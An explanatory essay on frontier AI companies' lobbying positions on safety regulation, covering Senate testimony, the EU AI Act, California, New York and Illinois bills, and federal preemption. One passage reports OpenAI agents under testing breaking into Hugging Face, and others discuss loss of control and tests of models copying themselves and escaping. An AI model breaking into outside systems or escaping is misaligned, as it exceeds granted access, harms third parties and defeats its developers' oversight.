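# Why frontier AI companies might oppose regulation now while expecting the risks to grow

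## What the companies say about risk, and what regulation would ask of them

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or AI labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders describe the technology's dangers in terms that few industries use about their own products. Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Both remarks appear in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The companies also expect the dangers to grow as the models improve. Yet some of them have lobbied against laws meant to limit those dangers,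 and it is not obvious why a company that expects rising risk would want fewer rules in the meantime.

### Warnings and positions, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would enact, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

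Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. In his written statement, he told the Commerce Committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, and that its capabilities would create "new risk areas" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI would be, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

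These answers conflict, but less than the headlines suggested. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process on the European model, which few witnesses would defend. When Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. In 2023 he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of that day. But in 2025, when he forecast that such systems were less than four years away, he was no longer enthusiastic about prior approval.

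OpenAI has since changed its position again. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Axios (2025) that a federal institute could test models under a voluntary scheme and that, in exchange, companies should be protected from liability under dozens of state AI laws. On 9 September 2026 Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked Congress for binding rules. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

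Anthropic's case is different because the company has long argued for more regulation. In June 2026 it published a paper calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries, and Amodei called for binding rules. Within the same fortnight, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model until then, and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* set these events side by side. The tension is between what Anthropic asks of governments and how fast it builds, and an explanation of OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 may not explain it.

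### AGI, abuse and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Altman conceded in 2025 that the term is weakly defined, and said OpenAI uses it to mean a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 as the start of the AGI era. "Superintelligence" usually means something beyond human ability, but one proposed ban on it would also cover AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, and the summary of their bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

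The companies mostly describe two kinds of danger. Abuse risk is the chance that people use an AI system to cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Altman and Amodei warned of both at the United Nations in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had also warned of both in June, listing cyber offence and biological misuse alongside autonomy and alignment (the problem of making a model pursue what its developers intend).

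The distinction between abuse and loss of control matters when designing rules. Abuse requires a user, so a developer can reduce it by training the model to refuse certain requests, screening customers, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Loss of control can begin before the model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was still testing its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for such an incident.

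### What each kind of rule would change

The lightest rules oblige a developer to publish a safety plan, stating which dangers it tests for and which results would lead it to hold a model back, and to report incidents to an authority. The company would still choose most of the plan's content, but it would give up some secrecy and could no longer drop a promise quietly. How much it must report depends on what counts as an incident. According to a press account reposted by longform.social, the reporting duty in OpenAI's proposals covers critical incidents with deployed models, including dangerous behaviour and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. A duty worded that way might not cover a break-in by a model still in testing.

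Outside audits go further, since a developer must open its models, test results and internal records to people it does not employ. In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed audits by firms that the Commerce Department had accredited, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported. How much an audit constrains a company depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks only whether the company follows its own plan lets the company decide how strict that plan is. Altman's 2023 proposal was more demanding, because auditors would certify whether a model met safety thresholds set by the government. Amodei now also wants evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). They could see how staff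 apply the safety rules day to day, which an annual visit would mostly miss.

Under a liability regime, a developer needs no permission and files no plan, but it pays if its product causes harm, so before release it has to consider how a court would judge its precautions. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured a standard of reasonable care, under which a company is liable for harm if it neglected precautions that a sensible company would have taken. Altman agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility but said he did not yet know what the right framework was. Whether liability counts as light or heavy regulation is debatable. Developers can face heavy damages for ordinary harms, but the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take care.

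Under licensing, or approval before release, a developer may not go ahead until an agency agrees. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, compared it to the way the US Food and Drug Administration handles medicines. The company would present a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge it. Licensing also requires a threshold for deciding which models need a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he preferred one based on capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or to manipulate people's beliefs. Smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would work under a different framework. For a developer above it, the main drawback is delay, because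 an expensive finished model earns nothing while the reviewers work.

Some current proposals would let the government halt AI development without requiring companies to have a licence. Under the House bill with the Commerce-accredited auditors, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". On 30 November 2026, Amodei also asked for the government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. If the agency is slow or short of staff, a company that needs a licence has to wait, while a company subject only to a halt power can carry on.

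A pause is the most restrictive of these rules. Developers would stop building more capable models for a set time, or until they met stated conditions, whether or not anyone had found a fault in a particular model. Anthropic has given a small voluntary example. It delayed its next flagship model's pretraining, the long and costly first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance. Smaller-scale research continued. A legal pause would also bind a company's rivals, so it would mostly delay the company's work, whereas pausing alone lets competitors gain on it.

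These rules require such different things that a company can oppose one and support another without contradicting itself. Montgomery told the senators in 2023 that IBM saw no need for a new agency, and in the same testimony asked for strict rules on high-risk uses of AI. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, with no restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Similarly, a company may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

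A preference for federal over state law can still have the same effect as opposing regulation. If a company fights a state bill that is about to pass and supports a federal bill that has little chance, the likely result is no law. Before September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to act in place of the states, and Congress has rarely managed to pass rules for the technology industry. A company's support for regulation therefore counts for more when it is for a specific bill, and still more when that bill could pass.

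### Actions, stated reasons and motives

Arguments about the companies' sincerity often mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some claims are about documented actions, such as testifying, writing to a legislator, paying lobbyists, endorsing a bill or releasing a model. Transcripts, letters and official filings settle most disputes about these actions. For example, the record includes both Altman's use of the word "disastrous" and the question that prompted it.

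In 2025 Altman said that rules on data, infrastructure or products could make American developers less competitive, and that people would then use a better product from somewhere else. His statement alone doesn't show whether this concern motivated him. Researchers can test this by checking whether OpenAI gives the same reason to different audiences, and whether its position changes when the facts behind the reason change.

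Outside observers have inferred several motives for the companies' positions. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, on thezvi's blog, suggests that Altman may have changed his position between 2023 and 2025 because he was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood in Washington. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press think Anthropic and OpenAI are now seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that would protect their dominance and burden smaller competitors.

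A company may benefit from a rule without supporting it for that reason. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards OpenAI had proposed for California could push costs onto smaller developers if the requirements came to cover them. The critics' account is therefore possible, but OpenAI's wish to confine national rules to a handful of companies counts somewhat against it, although lawmakers could widen the scope later. Internal documents and the testimony of former staff would be better evidence. So would conduct that hurts the company and fits only one motive, but such cases are rare. Anthropic's delay put it at a competitive disadvantage; Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. But the delay also came less than two weeks after the company's shares began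 trading, and just after an election that had made safety legislation more likely, so worry about either its models or its reputation could explain it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for binding federal safety rules, but Congress has passed none. In September, their chief executives and those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. CityNews reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and take over in January 2027. Trump, who could veto whatever they pass, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

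## What companies asked lawmakers to change in individual bills

Most of the binding rules that frontier developers have fought over came from the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois. Several of the companies' letters and filings on these bills are public, so readers can compare what a company requested with the resulting text.

### The EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023

The draft AI Act put its strictest requirements, on transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". In 2022 European lawmakers were still deciding whether general-purpose models belonged in that class by default. OpenAI argued that they did not. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's dealings with the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees raised the matter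 with officials in Brussels in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page White Paper in September.

In the White Paper, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI recommended dropping an amendment that would have classed generative systems as high risk if their output could pass for human work, and relying instead on a clause requiring providers to label AI content. It wanted to make safety updates to its systems quickly, without a long official assessment first. It also sought exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to choose from.

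These requests had some merit. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about how customers will use it than the maker of a program that screens job applicants does, so it is harder for the developer to assess the risk in advance. A rule that delays a safety fix can also leave the public less protected. But OpenAI described its own precautions at length and suggested that they should keep its models out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted about its safety measures and then refused to have them set as a legal minimum.

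The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out both the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and the amendment OpenAI disliked. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments, steps to prevent illegal content and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this new category. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Leufer thought closely matched what OpenAI wanted.

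"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. The result did match OpenAI's request, but it is an inference that OpenAI helped bring it about. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Meta as another company that opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models. OpenAI also said that it had written the White Paper because policymakers requested it. Broader research on lobbying doesn't settle whether OpenAI influenced the result. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) coded 100 press articles about the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits and counted 249 instances that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Such a count indicates how widespread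 an argument was, but not which company was responsible for a particular clause.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed a law for models that cost more than $100 million to train. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, complained in a joint letter with other groups that the spring version would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training began. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

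By the middle of the year Wiener had softened the part about training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill under which developers would set up a governance programme before training, then assess the model's risks and submit to an outside audit before using or releasing it. Fortune (2024) reported that they would also need a "full shutdown" capability, a way to switch off a dangerous model. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought large amounts of computing power. The bill targeted catastrophes, which it defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

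In June, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they aren't equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). He also objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and to obligations on open-source providers that he considered unrealistic, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The liability objection is strongest for open models, because Meta can't monitor or shut down copies of a model once it has published the weights. A duty to prevent harm from those copies might in practice forbid publication. A supporter of the bill could reply that a developer that can't take a model back has more reason to test it thoroughly before release.

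According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google argued that pre-release evaluations and state oversight would burden developers and fragment regulation, and it wanted any rules to align with federal work. Elon Musk of xAI, by contrast, said that California should probably pass the bill.

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose his bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are national security matters, and that the federal government has the specialists and intelligence agencies to deal with them. He said that states would weaken both levels of government if they hired from the same small pool of experts, and that decisions about open models also involve export controls and investment rules, which are federal. He added that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out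 of California, and quoted a congresswoman's warning that companies might not release models there.

Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to having state bodies enforce protections against weapons of mass destruction. But he proposed no amendment, and it is hard to see how redrafting could have satisfied him, because he objected to California making the rule at all. Secondary accounts have made his letter sound more specific than it was. For example, the Future of Life Institute's table lists third-party evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's objections, but the letter of 21 August contains no objection to either.

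Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day, was less hopeful about Congress. He accepted that national security might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but was "concerned that Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought serious misuse of AI could be one to three years away. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed binding rules, so Amodei's forecast about Congress has proved more accurate than Kwon's hopes.

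### How one duty in SB 1047 changed

Anthropic had sent the legislature a detailed list of amendments a month earlier, on 23 July. It said it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if lawmakers made all of the changes (Anthropic, 2024). The most important change concerned the safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a developer's safety plan. The table shows the protocol requirement before the August amendments, in Anthropic's proposal, and after the amendments.

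| | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Amended bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan must achieve | Testing that gives "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe | Whatever the company decides, as long as it publishes the plan | Details left to the company, which must take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophe |
| Who shapes the standard | A new Frontier Model Division | No state agency | No Division; an existing agency gives non-binding guidance and sets binding requirements for auditors |
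| What the state can do before any harm | Sue for large penalties | Act only on a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Narrower powers, but the Attorney General can still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |

Under the July wording, a developer needs tests good enough to support the conclusion that its model will not cause a catastrophe. If no such tests exist, the developer cannot meet the standard, however hard it tries. "Reasonable care", a phrase that also appears in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, applies to the developer's conduct rather than the evidence about the model, so a company can meet that standard even if some doubt about the model remains.

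Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can help with some steps in making a dangerous virus. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, and the refusals mostly work, but it can't rule out that someone will get around them. Under the July bill, the state could sue for penalties before anyone was hurt, arguing that the tests gave no reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's version, if the developer had published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it, the state could not act unless the danger was imminent. A court would examine the quality of the plan only after a catastrophe. Under the amended bill, an outside auditor would have to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene before release. The developer could defend itself by showing that its precautions were as good as its competitors'.

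The amendment lowered the duty considerably, but less than Anthropic wanted. Amodei called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits likely outweighed its costs. He was still uneasy about the auditors' instructions, which he found ambiguous, and about the Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurred.

Anthropic based its objection to the July wording of SB 1047 on its own experience. It had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan of the kind the bill would require, and had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. The company argued that best practices were still being researched, so state agencies with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about which tests work, and the law would then lock the industry into poor ones. It also said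 that a developer can't list every later test before a training run starts, because a run can last several months, and that one passage of the bill could be read as forbidding outside experts to test a model that hadn't already been tested.

Unlike Meta, which tried to avoid liability for what customers do with a model, Anthropic wanted lawmakers to rely mainly on liability. The company wrote in a letter that a court would rightly not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so it should share responsibility if a weak safety plan contributed to a disaster. However, nobody would test a weak plan in court until after a catastrophe. Anthropic conceded in the same letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks. Amodei's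 August letter also mentioned insurance and private regulators as ways to strengthen those incentives.

The August text did not include several of Anthropic's smaller requests, which were to drop the customer checks for cloud companies, narrow the protections for whistleblowers and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic's influence on the rest of the text is unusually well documented. Its dated letter made specific requests, the amended text matches many of them, and Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

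Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. No public document shows that the letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta were decisive, and members of California's delegation in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged him to veto it. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

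### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on future rules. Their recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had vetoed but contained no serious discussion of legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In line with these recommendations, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks but, unlike the vetoed bill, did not hold them liable for catastrophes. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

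The industry still objected to the weaker bill. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* found that trade groups and investors had changed their complaints to fit it and were raising them mostly in Wiener's office. In 2024, such opponents had warned loudly that liability would stifle small companies. They kept lobbying after liability was removed, so it can't have been their only objection. The move to private meetings also leaves outsiders with less of a record to study.

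OpenAI put one request in writing. In an August 2025 letter, Chris Lehane asked Newsom to have California accept certain federal and international frameworks as a way of complying with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Otherwise, a company that already follows Europe's rules and lets a federal agency test its models would have to prove much the same thing again to each state. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay, calls the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company would choose whichever rules suited it best. Whether that is fair depends on how strict the substitute is and whether the company can leave it. If the federal standard is as strict as the state's, the company avoids only paperwork, but it may be able to leave an agreement that it entered voluntarily.

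Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI later told Fortune that it had worked with lawmakers in California and New York on their safety laws.

In New York, opposition to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came largely through trade groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both have ties to Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. They argued that it could conflict with federal policy and that its restrictions were too broad. The AI Alliance, which also has links to Meta, sent its own letter. These letters are weaker evidence of what Google or Meta wanted than Sherman's letter is for Meta, because a trade group's members may not agree on every clause. The industry's allies later targeted the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, with election spending.

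RAISE became law in a reduced form. According to a Transformer article reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), the original version required outside audits, and legislators removed the requirement because of industry opposition. This journalist's explanation would be stronger if a legislator had confirmed it, as Wiener did for SB 1047, or if companies had asked for that deletion in one of the letters. The amended act uses much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

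### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed it and backed another bill, SB 3261, Munis (2026) reported that April in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have limited developers' liability for disasters in which an AI model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not have been liable unless it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it had to publish a safety plan, follow the plan before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so the bill would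 have protected a qualifying developer that had merely been careless.

A developer with such a plan could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by Europe's code for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency examine its models. This resembles Lehane's request to California six months earlier. OpenAI may have influenced the draft, but the resemblance isn't evidence of who wrote the clause, since companies across the industry often asked for this sort of harmonisation.

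Critics thought the bargain was very one-sided. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is typically legally irrelevant when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said companies would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said it supported the approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

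In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to the article in Miller's post. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it brought state rules closer to emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on liability as an endorsement.

The text of the bill makes this explanation hard to accept in full. Developers had to publish the safety plan and the report only if they wanted the liability shield. Without the liability clause, the bill would do little more than ban false certificates about agreements with federal agencies. OpenAI may have cared more about consistent rules than about the shield, but it is hard to support this bill and be neutral about the liability clause.

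At the same time, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a later version of SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the Senate, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. From 2028, they must also hire an auditor each year who has no financial interest in them and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents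 within 72 hours.

The two Illinois bills set different conditions for federal law to replace them. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted any overlapping requirements, even weak ones. Under SB 315, a federal rule can replace the state's only if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, including on audits. If SB 3444 had passed, a company could have lobbied for a weak federal law to escape the state one, but it would also have lost the state's liability shield.

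### Which provisions the companies resisted

Companies put up the least resistance to publishing a safety plan and telling the truth about it. Anthropic called this the "safety core" of SB 1047 and fought to keep it. By then, 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such plans, so for most frontier developers the requirement meant making an existing promise binding. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned whistleblower protections in their long letters against the bill. But Anthropic objected to the protections because it feared their broad wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets.

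The companies disagreed about liability. Meta opposed it, Anthropic proposed to build SB 1047 around it, and OpenAI first supported a bill that would have removed most of it, then said it had never wanted that provision. Lawmakers have nonetheless retreated from liability, and SB 53 relies on transparency. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the Attorney General can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Google the share is far smaller.

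The companies pushed back hardest against letting a public authority decide, before any harm, whether a model was safe enough. OpenAI had asked Europe not to require a lengthy assessment of its safety updates, and Google and Meta opposed the assessments that SB 1047 would have required before release. Even Anthropic, the most favourable of the large developers, would support that bill only if it removed most of the state's power to act before harm. None of the three state laws requires an agency to approve a model. The closest requirement in the Senate's version of SB 315 is to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model in Illinois, which amounts to registration.

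The companies' positions have changed most on audits. Anthropic had doubts about the audit rules in SB 1047, and New York dropped its audit requirement under pressure, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI supported compulsory audits in Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic also accepted the 72-hour deadline it had called a distraction two years earlier. This may be partly because the field had matured. In August 2024, Amodei wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, and SB 315 came within that period.

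The two bills also give auditors different tasks. SB 1047's auditors would have had to consider whether the developer was taking reasonable care. In the Senate's text of SB 315, the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has covered the required topics and is following its own framework. The developer sets the thresholds for danger in that framework. These audits start in 2028, so no developer has yet had to publish an unfavourable one.

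## Federal preemption, lobbying budgets and election spending

Congress can override the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as it can most state laws that affect interstate business. Lawyers call this preemption. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, while ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the federal law. If Congress passed a federal ceiling, a company that dislikes several state laws could be rid of them all at once.

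### How preemption can deregulate

Overriding state law can strengthen regulation. If Congress adopted Illinois's audit rule for the whole country and barred states from adding to it, developers would face more outside scrutiny than most states now require. But a ban on state rules can take effect as soon as the president signs it, whereas federal duties usually have to wait until an agency writes detailed rules and hires people to enforce them. In the meantime, neither level of government regulates developers. If Congress bars state rules and writes none of its own, that gap lasts until Congress acts again.

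Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised this objection in November 2025, when Republican leaders wanted to use the annual defence bill to ban state AI rules. It warned that the ban would strip states of authority "without putting any federal guardrails in place", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The group wanted minimum federal standards instead.

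### The patchwork argument

The companies' main argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws is costly and slows innovation. The argument has some merit. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules on training in effect apply everywhere, even though most Americans can't vote for the legislators who set them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said at a May 2026 discussion that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

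The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was one of the trade groups that asked for a veto of New York's RAISE Act. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or some 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That amount depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which the two sides dispute, and the CCIA used its own assumptions about it.

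States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the same analysis. But many state laws govern particular uses of AI, addressing matters such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and algorithmic discrimination, and the main bills in the House would mostly leave such laws alone. The three state laws on frontier safety closely resemble one another, so a company can use much of the same paperwork for all three. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states imposed conflicting duties on training or testing.

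Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at the May discussion that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ. This gives companies a reason to seek preemption early, even if no federal replacement is ready.

### Attempts to override state law, 2025 to 2026

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in exchange for collaboration with the government in its March 2025 submission to the White House. Under the terms Lehane described to Axios, a voluntary testing scheme would have replaced developers' liability under state laws.

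Republicans in Congress went further that summer by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The moratorium would have run until about 2035. If the forecast Altman gave senators that May was right, that period would have included the arrival of artificial general intelligence and several years afterwards. An attempt to block state AI laws through the defence bill that autumn also failed.

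On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order makes state laws expensive to keep, through lawsuits and lost funding, but does not itself repeal them.

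In March 2026 the administration also released a legislative framework, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

At least two states have retreated from AI regulation without a court ruling against them. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were pending. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell how much the suits contributed. Musk, who runs xAI, had supported another state's AI bill, SB 1047, but his company challenged Colorado's law in court. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed requiring public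 safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

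The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. States could still have regulated what happens at or after a model's deployment, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in force. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would also have imposed federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

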